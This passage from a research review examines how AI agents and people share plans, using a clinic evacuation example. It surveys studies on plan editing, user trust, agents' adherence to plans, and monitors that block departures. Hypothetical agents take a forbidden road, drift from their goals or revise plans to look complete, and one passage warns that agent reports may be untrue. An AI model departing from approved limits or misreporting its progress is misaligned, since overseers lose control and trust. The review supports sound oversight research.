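The software uses the agent's name to pass the work to the right program and takes the steps in order. The details are ordinary text. During execution, a language model called the Orchestrator repeatedly decides whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs replacing. The system has no constraint manager to work out whether the ambulance can arrive by 18:00.

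Mozannar and colleagues state that the plan users see "does not match the agent's internal representation", although any edit must be translatable into the agent's plan, but then describe the representation as shared between user and agent. Perhaps they mean that both work from the same list of steps, while the Orchestrator also keeps a record of its progress that users can't edit. In either case, an edit to the displayed plan isn't final, because the Orchestrator generates an updated plan from the edited version and submits that for approval. If the manager deletes a step, she has to check that it is still missing from the next version.

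*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for scientists that puts the plan into the user's document as a bulleted list. The user can assign each step to herself or to the agent, and the software always stops at her steps and waits. Each step also produces one of five types of output: papers, authors, topics, short text entries or longer text. The assignments and output types have fixed meanings, and the language model interprets the rest. If the user changes a step so much that later ones no longer make sense, the system deletes the later steps and writes new ones. At the clinic, replacing "send the ambulance" with "ask the fire service for a truck" could erase corrections the manager had already made to later steps.

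### Plans as graphs

AMBIPOM, a prototype from Megagon Labs, displays its plan as boxes joined by arrows. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, explain that each box contains an instruction, the name of one agent, and named inputs and outputs. An arrow means that one box's output is another box's input. Part of the clinic's plan might read:

```
[search]  Find which roads to the school are open.    → open_roads
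[search]  Find the driving time on each of open_roads. → drive_times
[math]    Compute the latest departure from drive_times
          and deadline.                               → latest_departure
```

A program can check that every input has a source and can work out that a change to `open_roads` affects `latest_departure`, but it can't check that `drive_times` is in minutes, since the language model is given only the name and the instruction. The arrows also leave out some of what an HTN records. AMBIPOM's planner has instructions to draw them only where data passes between boxes. No data passes between securing the medicines and boarding the bus, so somebody would have to invent an output such as `medicines_secured` to show that the medicines must be secured first.

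The graph makes some edits exact, which a list of sentences in a chat can't do:

| What the user does | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|
| Adds, deletes or rewords a box, or redraws an arrow | The program makes exactly that change |
| Merges or splits boxes by hand | The program makes exactly that change |
| Presses "auto-merge" or "auto-split" | A language model writes the replacement, and the program inserts it |
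| Selects some boxes and types a comment | A language model rewrites those boxes, and the program keeps the others |
| Types a comment on the whole plan | A language model rewrites everything |

If the manager rewords a box, the program stores her exact words, but a language model has to interpret them when the plan runs and may not interpret them as she intended.

### Trusting a plan that can't work

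*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the largest study of how people judge such plans. It reports results from 248 online participants, who each handled six everyday tasks with an agent, including changing currency, setting alarms and booking flights. The agent's initial plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan, some could intervene while the agent carried it out, some could do both and some neither.

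In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, and the agent's plan put both into one main step. The software turned each main step into exactly one action, so the unedited plan always dropped a transaction. Although participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, 80 and 89 percent of the two groups that couldn't edit the plan trusted it to produce a correct outcome. People who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step in two, which would have fixed the problem, but only 10 to 13 percent of them ended up with the right transactions.

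The plan was easy to read, which was probably part of the problem. Anyone who reads a step with two transactions in it will expect two transactions, but the software accepted only executions with one action per step. Nothing on the screen drew attention to this difference in meaning.

People's trust was well placed in only 3 to 27 percent of cases for the three flawed plans, compared with 75 to 97 percent for the sound ones. The low figures somewhat exaggerate people's gullibility, because He, Demartini and Gadiraju counted trust as misplaced whenever a plan fell short of their top rating. One of the flawed plans, for paying a credit card bill, still gave the right result 78 percent of the time when the agent ran it unaided, so it wasn't foolish to trust it. The currency plan is better evidence of gullibility because it could not succeed as written.

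Letting people edit plans didn't make their trust more accurate, and it made some plans and results worse. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They slightly improved the currency plan but made all three sound plans worse on average. In the alarm task, people who left the plan to the agent got the right result in 89 to 95 percent of cases, compared with 75 to 82 percent for those who could edit it. Being able to edit also made the work more mentally demanding and left people less confident in the plan.

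Intervening during execution helped more in one case, planning a trip to Japan. The agent made a sound plan but usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could check each action raised the success rate from at most 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and the one-action rule was specific to this system. Nobody could return to the plan once execution had begun, and the money wasn't real. A better model would write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws might be harder to spot. More recent studies of agents' finished work suggest that people still struggle to spot flaws. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no error message. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display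 that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Better editing tools, no better plans

He, Kim and colleagues tested whether better tools help people repair plans. Their 13 participants came from an industry research lab, and most used language models constantly. Each received eight plans that could contain errors, and had to correct them and answer questions such as how far apart two basketball players were born. They used the full version of the tool, AMBIPOM, for four plans and a basic version for the other four. In the basic version, they could only edit boxes and arrows by hand or comment on the whole plan.

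| Measure | Basic tools | Full tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71% | 63% |
| Essential steps in the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of direct editing, out of 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The difference in correct answers is about four tasks out of 52, so it isn't evidence that richer tools do harm. But they didn't help either, even though people edited more with them and found editing less tiring.

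Participants saw a trade-off between effort and risk. Editing by hand did what they intended but took work, and it was nobody's favourite method. Asking the model to rewrite everything was easy, but one person compared it to "rolling a dice". Most people mixed methods, using a comment for a large change and then fixing details by hand. Of the participants' 178 written comments, 169 were commands such as "split this node", and nine described what was wrong. Participants mostly used the language model as a quick way to make a change they had already worked out.

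The researchers also saw people check less as the sessions went on. People recalculated numbers and inspected intermediate results at first, but later accepted answers that looked plausible. The sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, so fatigue is a likely cause, but the researchers only observed this decline and did not measure it. A manager reviewing her tenth plan of the day may well do the same, though no study here followed people for that long in real, high-stakes work.

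Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour, with three tasks running at once. Seven edited plans before the agent carried them out, usually to add their own preferences. Three found that the agent didn't incorporate their changes. One noticed that the agent was looking for aquarium prices somewhere other than the aquarium's own website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the plans improved the results.

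In a separate test without people, a language model with access to a human-written solution played the user, and Magentic-UI's success rate on 162 questions rose from 30 to 52 percent. The simulated user commented on plans, but it also helped when the agent got stuck and answered the question itself when the agent gave up, which happened in 18 percent of tasks. The gain therefore doesn't measure the effect of plan review alone.

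Cocoa's evaluation has a similar difficulty. Sixteen researchers used it on questions from their own projects in late 2024 and found it easier to steer than a chat window with the same GPT-4o agent, and no harder to use. But the chat window had no editable plan, and users couldn't take over a step or correct its output before the next one began. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it would also have been useful to compare Cocoa with a chat that had to show an editable plan. Seven other researchers then used Cocoa for a week and valued being able to divide the work explicitly.

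### What happens when a user asks for one change?

He, Kim and colleagues also tested how well the language model could repair a plan when told what to change. They damaged 200 correct plans in various ways to make 1,150 broken ones. Because they knew what they had changed, they could write an instruction to reverse each change and compare the repaired plan with the original.

GPT-4o received the broken plan and the instruction, then either wrote a complete new plan or rewrote only the affected boxes, which the program put back into the old plan. It could also write a sequence of edit commands, such as adding a box and connecting it, for the program to apply one by one. The researchers tried edit commands only on the 250 broken plans for arithmetic problems, where they also executed the repaired plans to check the answers.

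On these problems, execution accuracy was 0.84 for complete new plans and 0.55 for edit commands. The second figure leaves out 53 command sequences that contained an invalid step and that the program therefore couldn't apply. A user would count those as failures too, which brings it down to 0.44. The published rates imply these numbers of correct answers:

| Change requested | Whole plan rewritten | Edit commands |
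|---|---|---|
| Reword a box | 43 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Give a box to another agent | 43 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Add a box | 43 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Merge two boxes in sequence | 43 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Merge two parallel boxes | 38 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Edit commands worked well when the change stayed inside one box. Adding or merging boxes takes several commands, and each has to fit the plan produced by the earlier ones, so an early mistake can make the later commands fail. Some of the failures with rewritten plans probably came from mistakes by the agents that executed them, not from the repair. When the request was to give a box to another agent, the rewritten plans were almost identical to the originals, yet seven in 50 still led to a wrong answer.

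Edit commands never altered a box outside the requested change. Rewriting the whole plan left 97 to 100 percent of those boxes unchanged, depending on the kind of change requested. At 97 percent, about one in four revisions to a plan with ten other boxes would include an unrequested change.

Suppose the manager asks for a porter to meet the ambulance at the school. This adds a step and connects it to others, so the agent should probably rewrite the plan. The manager may see the porter in the new version but not notice that "by the hill road" is missing from the second trip. For small changes, such as naming a different nurse, she can avoid this risk by editing the step herself, if the software allows it. For larger changes, a program can compare the old and new plans word for word and highlight every difference, which doesn't require a language model. One of AMBIPOM's users asked for a display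 like this, and He, Kim and colleagues recommend previewing changes before applying them.

Rewriting only the affected boxes worked badly. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems averaged 0.55 when the model was given only those boxes and 0.66 when it was also given the rest of the plan. The other boxes stayed intact, but the new ones often didn't do what the rest of the plan required.

The benchmark is easier than real use in one respect, because every instruction described the right repair, and those for whole plans identified boxes by number. A user who writes "this seems too slow" gives the model much less information. The instructions for partial rewrites were worded differently, so the comparison with whole-plan rewrites isn't perfectly even. Models have also improved since GPT-4o. When three models wrote plans for the 200 questions, GPT-3.5 produced 51 faulty plans and 16 that the software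 couldn't read, while GPT-5-mini produced five faulty plans and no unreadable ones. Most of the faults were broken connections and mismatched variables, which have little to do with what a user wants.

### A plan mode for spreadsheets

The best evidence on what people contribute during planning comes from Kumar and colleagues, who built a plan mode for an agent in Microsoft Excel. In February 2026, they had 24 regular spreadsheet users do one task in plan mode and a similar one in "Act Mode", where the agent began editing at once. Half made a household budget and a personal schedule. The other half used large tables of data to choose a holiday and a film. Both modes ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

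The planning agent could ask questions and then had to write a plan of at most seven steps, one sentence each, without technical details. Users could reorder, reword or delete steps, or run only the first few. If they left a question unanswered, the agent made an assumption and put it in the plan.

People answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. Only 10 of the 24 made any change to the first plan they saw, and only two edited it directly. Six ran part of a plan before the rest. The researchers counted each requirement that people expressed, such as a category of expenses or a limit on hotel prices, and recorded what had prompted it:

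| What prompted the requirement | Plan Mode, average per task | Act Mode, average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the agent | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| A question from the agent | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| The plan | 0.7 | – |
| The agent's changes to the workbook | 1.3 | 3.1 |

So with planning, much of the conversation happened before the agent started work. People spent fewer turns correcting the workbook (1.4 on average, compared with 2.2), and the agent generated about a third less text. But the whole task took more turns and lasted 10.4 minutes instead of 8.8.

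The finished workbooks contained similar kinds of information, and 22 people were very satisfied with their workbook from Plan Mode, compared with 23 for Act Mode. Most people still preferred Plan Mode, especially for longer tasks and for making something new. Fourteen liked being able to edit or rearrange the steps, though almost none of them did so. Kumar and colleagues think feeling in control has value even when people don't use that control. This is a reasonable point about comfort, but people can also feel comfortable with a plan that is certain to fail, as the currency plan shows.

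Nine people who gave many requirements at the start enjoyed Act Mode more. Seven people said they liked Act Mode because it made refining the workbook easier or quicker. One person whose way of working didn't suit planning said that anyone who had to plan that much might as well do it without an AI.

The study has several weaknesses. The tasks took about 15 minutes, and almost none of the participants had used a spreadsheet agent before. Only the Plan Mode tutorial demonstrated special features, which may have made that version seem more impressive. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has since released a plan mode in Excel. They compared what the workbooks contained but not whether the formulas were correct, so they could have missed a reduction in errors from Plan Mode.

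### Is it the plan or the questions?

In the spreadsheet study, the agent's questions drew out almost six times as many requirements as the plan did. They also prompted 82 percent of the follow-ups, in which people added detail to something they had already asked for. Five of Magentic-UI's 12 users wanted more clarifying questions or thought the agent should have asked some. An agent seems to learn what a user wants mostly by asking questions.

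The numbers don't prove this, because everyone in Plan Mode got both questions and a plan. People may have had little to add to the plan because they had just answered the questions. Some may have answered more carefully because they knew a plan would follow. The agent may also have needed fewer corrections because it had organized the job before starting, whether or not anyone read the plan.

An agent can ask only about matters it recognizes as open, and showing its plan can partly make up for this limit. If it assumes that the low road is the obvious route, it won't ask the manager about roads, and she may not think to mention them. A plan that includes "drive to the school by the low road" lets her object. But the Excel plans left out technical details so that users and the agent could work on requirements and larger design decisions. A clinic plan written in the same style might contain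 only "move the stretcher patients to the school", which the manager could read quickly but would learn nothing from about the road.

The questions can also steer people. Participants answered most of the questions and usually left the plan unchanged, so Kumar and colleagues suggest that the workbooks may largely have reflected what the agent prioritized. For example, a manager who answers five good questions about vehicles may think that vehicles were the only thing to decide.

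Software developers say planning with an agent is useful partly for the discussion itself. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers had agents help write the plan to expose assumptions and missing details, and some compared several agents' views to find weak points. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who doesn't trust the agent's answers but finds their own mistakes through the back-and-forth. Another found code much less tiring to review after specifying exactly how to build it. These developers are experts who can recognize a bad plan in their own field, and their accounts don't measure whether the software got better. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files in open-source projects and found that they mostly listed steps, the files to change and the tests to run. According to the study,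 whether such files improve the results is still the most pressing open question.

An experiment with four groups could separate the two effects. One group would get questions from the agent, one a plan, one both, and one neither. The researchers would give everyone a few private facts, such as a road that floods early, and let the agent ask about only some of them. They could then count how many of these facts the finished work reflected. If people who got only questions did as well as people who got both, the plan would add little beyond reassurance. If the plan helped with the facts the agent hadn't asked about, it would be worth the extra minutes of reading.

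## Do AI agents carry out the plan that was agreed?

Reading an agent's plan is worth the clinic manager's time only if the agent then follows it. In most language-model agents, the approved plan is just text in the prompt, alongside the request, the web pages the agent has opened and the results of its earlier actions. The model generates each new action from all of this text, and usually no other software checks the action against the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan as only "advisory". Even if the manager and the agent have agreed to "take the hill road on both trips", the agent can still book the second trip by the low road because a traffic website listed it as faster.

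### Scoring a run against its plan

Liu and colleagues measured plan adherence, the degree to which executed actions match the plan, in agents that repair software. The agents' standard instructions contain a plan with four phases: navigate to the faulty code (N), reproduce the bug with a new test (R), patch the code (P) and validate the patch (V). A program labels each action with one of these phases or as something outside the plan. It then computes three scores and combines them:

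```
PPC = planned phases that occur / planned phases
POC = most planned phases that first occur in the planned order / planned phases
PPF = planned phases / different phases that are planned or occur
PC  = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)
```

PPC falls when the agent skips a phase, POC when it changes the order, and PPF when it adds something. Suppose an agent reproduces the bug, then looks for the faulty code, patches it, runs the project's existing tests and stops. The plan requires new tests for validation, so running the old ones counts as an extra phase, X. The run is R N P X:

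- PPC is 3/4, because V is missing.
- POC is 2/4. N should come before R, so at most two phases are in the planned order, such as N and P.
- PPF is 4/5, because X brings the number of different phases to five.
- PC is the cube root of 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.67.

The missing validation lowers both PPC and POC. Repeating a phase has no effect, because POC considers only the first time each phase occurs. An agent that validates its patch, changes it again and submits it without validating it again can still score 1. If the clinic's phases were "load, drive, unload", a single ambulance trip would also score 1, even though two patients would still be waiting for the second trip.

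### One plan, four models

Liu and colleagues ran the same agent software with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small on real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. They did 21,120 runs, which covered eight versions of the plan and included some repeats.

Devstral-small usually went through all four phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely for hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but left out parts of it, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in successful repairs than in failed ones, but the other two models did not.

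Every model made fewer successful repairs without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which mostly worked as the plan described even when they weren't given it. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which didn't follow the plan closely when it had one, so a plan can evidently help even a model that departs from it.

An incomplete plan was worse than no plan. When the researchers deleted only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently and repaired fewer of them than they did with no plan. The omission seems to have made the models less likely to take a step they would otherwise have taken without being told. DeepSeek-R1 also did much worse, but it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 runs, so its result is weaker evidence about the effect of the plan's content.

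Even the standard plan sometimes kept models from fixing bugs. After allowing for random variation, each model fixed between four and 16 bugs without a plan that it failed to fix with one. With the plan, the model wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing its patch to pass that test.

On SWE-bench Pro, adherence was 13 percent lower on average. The DeepSeek models in particular spent much of their effort alternating between navigating and patching, without reaching validation. This comparison is rough because it covers only 31 bugs, each of which at least one model had repaired.

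### Longer plans are harder to keep to

Liu and colleagues' agents received a plan written by developers. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had each model write its own. The plan then went to ReAct, a generic executor in which the same model reasons about the next action, takes it, reads the result and repeats. A rule-based checker looked for actions that matched the plan's steps in the right order. It ignored extra actions, but counted a run as not keeping to the plan if a single step was missing.

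| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Oota and colleagues summarize the first three benchmarks as 22 to 45 percent, which overlooks Gemma's 12 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

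On ALFWorld, agents followed 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some drop is expected because a longer plan has more steps to miss. An agent with an 85 percent chance of carrying out each step would complete 44 percent of five-step plans and 32 percent of seven-step plans. The actual drop was steeper, but agents could also run out of actions, since each run allowed only 24.

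People can disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. In one run, the plan was to fetch a pillow, put it on the sofa and then fetch a second one. The agent tried to pick up both at the start, then carried them over one at a time. That could count as breaking the plan's order or as a harmless attempt to save a trip. Two people who judged 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the checker agreed with each of them about as well. Liu and colleagues' two annotators and their program reached 0.99 when they sorted single actions into broad phases. Such phases are easy to recognize, but they leave out most of what a manager would want to check.

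### Executors that enforce the plan

Oota and colleagues also built an executor for each of four kinds of plan, so that software, not the model, determined what came next. The predefined executor follows a fixed list. The sequential one revises the remaining steps after each result, and the hierarchical one hands out subgoals in the planned order. The search executor tries several candidate plans, each from a fresh start, and a language-model judge picks the best run. Success rates on ALFWorld were:

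| Executor | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, with the plan in the prompt | 48% | 54% | 15% |
| Predefined | 56% | 55% | 52% |
| Sequential | 63% | 66% | 55% |
| Hierarchical | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Search | 92% | 80% | 50% |

The search executor raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 0.48 to 0.92, the highest rate reached. On SWE-bench Verified, the hierarchical executor raised the same model's rate from 0.36 to 0.44.

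Search had an advantage because it tried about three plans per task. When the researchers gave the generic agent three attempts without a plan and used the same kind of judge, its success rose only from 44 to 53 percent, so extra attempts explain only part of the gain. The clinic can evacuate its patients only once, so the hierarchical executor's 84 percent is a better guide for the manager.

The figures of 0.92 and 0.44 also come from using the most successful kind of plan for every task, which the researchers could identify only afterwards. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the kind of plan itself, it succeeded on 72 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 42 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

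These gains probably don't come mainly from better adherence. The predefined executor, which was the most rigid, helped DeepSeek and Qwen least. The more successful executors could divide up the work, revise the plan or try alternatives. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek's best executor completed 5.7 percent of tasks, about the same as the generic agent with no plan.

Enforcing the order of steps doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the plan, either. The hierarchical executor completed every step in only 30 to 41 percent of ALFWorld runs. The sequential executor completed all of its steps but solved at most 66 percent of the tasks. It rewrites the remaining plan as it goes, so it is almost certain to complete the latest version. Similarly, the clinic's agent would get a perfect completion score if it could change "two trips" to "one trip" and then make one trip.

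### Blocking some departures and advising on others

In later work, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues enforced only part of the plan (*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, 2026). Their program, LivePlan, checks each proposed action before the agent executes it. It blocks actions that skip a phase, such as submitting a patch without validating it, and actions that repeat in a loop. If the agent stays in one phase for more than seven steps, LivePlan only sends advice, because a hard bug may need a long search. After five blocks in a row, it lets the action through so the agent doesn't get stuck.

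LivePlan raised success rates by 5 to 15 percentage points with three models on two benchmarks. Much of this gain came from advice that a stronger language model wrote for the situation. When LivePlan's monitor used only standard messages, the gain on SWE-bench Pro was 2 to 6 points. Blocking bad steps helped, but the agent also needed a good suggestion for what to do instead.

In SAGE, a rival method, the stronger model reviewed a first attempt and wrote a whole new plan for the second. This lowered the success rate for two of the three models. In one run, the new plan included an edit to a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never produced a patch, although it had fixed the same bug without the plan.

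### Do newer models follow plans better?

LivePlan also recorded how often agents tried to skip a phase. On SWE-bench Pro, it detected such attempts in 80.7 percent of runs with DeepSeek-V3, 43.9 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1.9 percent with MiniMax-M2.5, which also repaired the most bugs. Better coding models may make this kind of monitoring less necessary. But navigating, patching and testing are standard practice in software development, so MiniMax-M2.5 may have been doing what it learned in training rather than following the plan.

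Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, show how to tell a habit from the influence of a plan. They chose tasks in which an agent could usefully look up either of two pieces of information first, A or B. Each agent received a plan that put A first, a plan that put B first, or no plan. In the retail customer-service tasks, gpt-5.6-luna looked up A first this often:

| Plan | A first |
|---|---|
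| A first | 90.9% |
| None | 84.9% |
| B first | 0.3% |

Switching to the B-first plan changed the result by 91 points, so the plan strongly affected what the model did. Removing the A-first plan changed the result by only six points because the model tended to do A first anyway, and that test alone could wrongly suggest that the model ignores plans. Similarly, if the clinic's agent takes the hill road, it may have chosen that road without the plan. A better test would be to ask for a different acceptable road and see whether the agent switches.

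The effect was also large with gpt-5.4-mini, and with gemini-3.8-flash on similar tasks in a second experiment. Newer models can therefore follow a short, clear priority. But the measurement ended with the first relevant lookup, so it doesn't show whether a model would still follow step 12 of a long plan.

Following the priority didn't reliably improve the final result. In 1,080 complete runs, success rates with a plan ranged from 19 percentage points lower to 8 points higher than without one, and none of the differences in the retail and airline tasks was statistically clear. None of these adherence studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 or used a plan that a user had discussed and approved.

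### Reminders and checks

The simplest remedy is to repeat the plan. When Liu and colleagues put it back into the prompt every five steps, all four models repaired more bugs, and DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely.

In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for a reason inside the models. They replayed the same run with and without the exchange in which the agent had stated its plan, and compared the model's internal state before each action. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference before the second action was about a quarter as large as before the first. This doesn't prove that the model had forgotten the plan, because the agent's later messages partly repeat it in both versions. In Qwen3, the difference grew over time.

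The experiments also covered deleting old messages, which software often has to do to save space in long tasks. The agent succeeded in 57 percent of runs with its full history and 22 percent with most of it deleted. After the deletion, keeping the plan in the prompt led to success in 21 percent of runs, and occasional reminders in 25 percent. An agent that still has "make two trips" in its prompt, but no record of whether it has made the first trip, can't follow the plan however often it is reminded. The prompts and the amount of retained text also differed between these conditions, so the comparison is only rough.

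A separate program can instead check the agent's recorded actions against the task hierarchy. This check doesn't depend on the model's attention, but like checking any plan against a hierarchy, it can be slow unless the record shows which task each action belongs to. A check after the run also comes too late to help in the ambulance example. Checking each action before the agent takes it, as LivePlan does, can prevent a mistake if the program can recognize it.

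### Telling adaptation from a harmful departure

An agent shouldn't always stick to its plan. Liu and colleagues recommend using adherence as a warning signal rather than maximizing it. In *ControlScope*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much freedom to revise is useful. In each run, the agent wrote a program and began executing it. Partway through, a reviewing model was either required to keep the program, allowed to change the inputs of the next call, or allowed to replace the rest of the program.

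Agents completed 13 of 20 file-handling tasks when they had to keep their program. With full freedom to change it, they completed 15 or 16 if the reviewer reasoned at length, but only 10 to 13 if it answered quickly. In one successful case, the reviewer noticed that reading student records one by one would use up the permitted calls, and switched to reading them in batches. In two failures, later revisions interrupted a new program that would have worked. On 585 tasks in another benchmark, full freedom raised the number completed only from 414 to 416.

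*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Goal-Plan-Action framework in which separate language-model judges assess whether the agent met the goal, whether its plan was good and whether it followed the plan. If the agent changed its plan, the judge of plan quality also considers whether the new plan addresses what prompted the change. On 59 test runs by a research agent, the full set of judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked, while a single general judge found at most 154. These figures don't include false alarms.

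The earlier test for safe delegation gives a more exact way to separate the cases. An adaptation is acceptable if it changes the listed steps but stays within the set of executions the manager accepts. A harmful departure leaves that set. Suppose the approved plan uses the hill road, and the manager wants everybody inside the school by 18:00 without using the low road:

| What the agent does | Does it follow the listed steps? | Would the manager accept it? |
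|---|---|---|
| Switches to the reopened bridge when the hill road closes | No | Yes |
| Takes the low road because it is faster | No | No |
| Keeps comparing routes until it is too late to leave | No | No |
| Keeps the ambulance waiting on the closed hill road | Yes | No |

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the third case goal drift. A temporary subgoal, finding the best route, replaces the main goal, although each action may look reasonable on its own. An adherence score would penalize the useful switch to the bridge but not the pointless wait.

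### Asking again when the plan changes

If the agent had to ask about every change, the manager would have to answer questions throughout the evacuation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent can act within the scope of an earlier decision without new approval, but should request any wider permission separately.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, turn this idea into a program. It keeps a graph of what the user has authorized, facts from trusted sources and the consequences that follow from them. Every entry has a version number. When an entry changes, the program invalidates only the entries that depend on it. Developers give each kind of consequence one of three rules:

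| Rule | When the agent may proceed | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Inherit | The user has authorized everything the consequence depends on | Sending the approved address to the driver |
| Bounded | The value is also within a limit the user set | A new arrival time before 18:00 |
| Confirm | The user has approved this particular consequence | Leaving an oxygen machine behind |

The plan has the last patients inside the school at 17:50. If traffic lengthens each of the three drives from 20 to 22 minutes, the old arrival time becomes invalid and the program calculates 17:56. This still meets the deadline, so the ambulance can continue. At 25 minutes per drive, the arrival time would be 18:05, and the program would have to ask the manager about the deadline. Her approval for the bus and the medicines would remain valid. The user can't change some rules, such as a legal limit on the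 number of passengers, and the program would block an action that broke one.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with three models on airline and retail tasks. It made the agents' actions safer than existing safeguards did, while task completion remained high. But developers have to write rules for every tool, which creates much the same bottleneck as writing a domain model, and the program can protect the user only from consequences those rules include.

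To tell an adaptation from a harmful departure, a plan representation and its execution log need to record:

- the version the user approved, kept separately from later revisions
- the purpose of each step
- the user's limits, kept separately from choices the planner made
- the step that each executed action belongs to
- what prompted each revision, and where that information came from
- which consequences need the user's approval.

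I-N-C-A has places for purposes, limits and reasons, but its four parts don't include approved versions or a log of actions. A list of sentences may leave out all six. If the list says only "take the hill road" and a landslide closes that road at 17:10, the agent can't tell what it may do. If the record shows that the planner chose the hill road and that the manager's only limits were the deadline and the ban on the low road, the agent can switch to the bridge immediately. If the manager had insisted on the hill road herself, the agent should call her before switching.

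## What does a shared plan give to human oversight?

If a plan records who set each limit, an agent can tell when it has to call the clinic manager. The same record could help her oversee the whole evacuation. She could approve the plan before anyone moves, limit what the executor may do, interrupt it, and work out afterwards who was responsible if something went wrong. The argument that a shared plan gives her these powers depends on four premises:

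1. She can read the plan.
2. Its terms mean the same to her as to the executor.
3. The executor has to keep to it.
4. She can see when the executor departs from it.

### What supports the premises and what defeats them

Designers know many ways to make a plan readable, such as grouping steps under familiar tasks, attaching reasons and hiding detail until someone asks for it. But people can read a plan easily and still miss its faults, as the users who trusted the impossible currency plan did.

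A domain model defines every term for the planner, but not for the manager, and a plan written as a list of sentences has no such model. Even so, the one-way condition for safe delegation requires only that the manager would accept everything the executor might do, not that the two agree perfectly on what the plan means.

Software can hold an executor to a plan by refusing some of its actions. A plan that is only text in a prompt cannot block actions, and agents often skip steps even in plans they wrote themselves. Binding the executor to the manager's limits is usually better than binding it to every step, because plans sometimes have to change.

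Miller argued that delegation makes departures easier to notice because it creates a small set of expected actions and results. In his example, an anesthesiologist supervises several subordinates. She reviews their plans at the start and gets periodic updates, and they may interrupt her only for significant deviations. Similarly, the clinic's program could call the manager only if the ambulance hasn't left by 17:35. This works if the reports are true. Miller wrote in 2014 that machines had never deliberately misled their supervisors, "to date at least". Nobody should assume the same of language-model agents, so the evidence should come from something the agent can't edit, such as the ambulance's own location signal.

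The manager can lose one of these powers and keep others. If she sees the log only the next morning, she can't interrupt anything, but she can still find out who took the low road. If she can't read the plan but a program enforces it, her ban on the low road still works, but her approval of the rest of the plan means little.

A person who interrupts an executor also needs to know where it is safe to stop. If she halts the ambulance halfway up the hill, she leaves two patients at the roadside. A plan that lists the effects of each step can show that the next safe point comes after unloading.

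Miller compared delegation to a contract: "perform within the space I have delegated to you and I won't blame you." A driver who takes the forbidden road breaks that contract. If he follows an approved plan over a bridge that turns out to be closed, he is not to blame under the contract, but the manager may be, even though she had no way of knowing about the closure. A fair record would therefore show where the entry for the bridge came from and what was on her screen when she approved the plan.

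### Writing authority into a plan

Tate included authority among the constraints in I-N-OVA, so a plan can contain a rule about who decides in the same way that it contains a deadline. A 1999 presentation from AIAI lists a "shared understanding of authority" among the things that people and programs need to have in common. It separates the authority to plan, which means handling open issues, from the authority to act. The clinic's plan might contain these entries:

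```
Which nurse rides on the bus
    planner decides and acts; no report needed
Which road the ambulance takes
    planner decides and acts; reports any change at once
    limit: never the low road
Leaving equipment behind
    planner proposes; manager approves
    if she hasn't answered by 17:30: take the equipment
Moving patients upstairs
    manager decides; planner may only suggest it
```

The rule for what a planner should do when no one answers is easy to forget. The ambulance has to leave with the second pair by 17:35, so a planner that waits indefinitely for an answer will miss the deadline if none comes.

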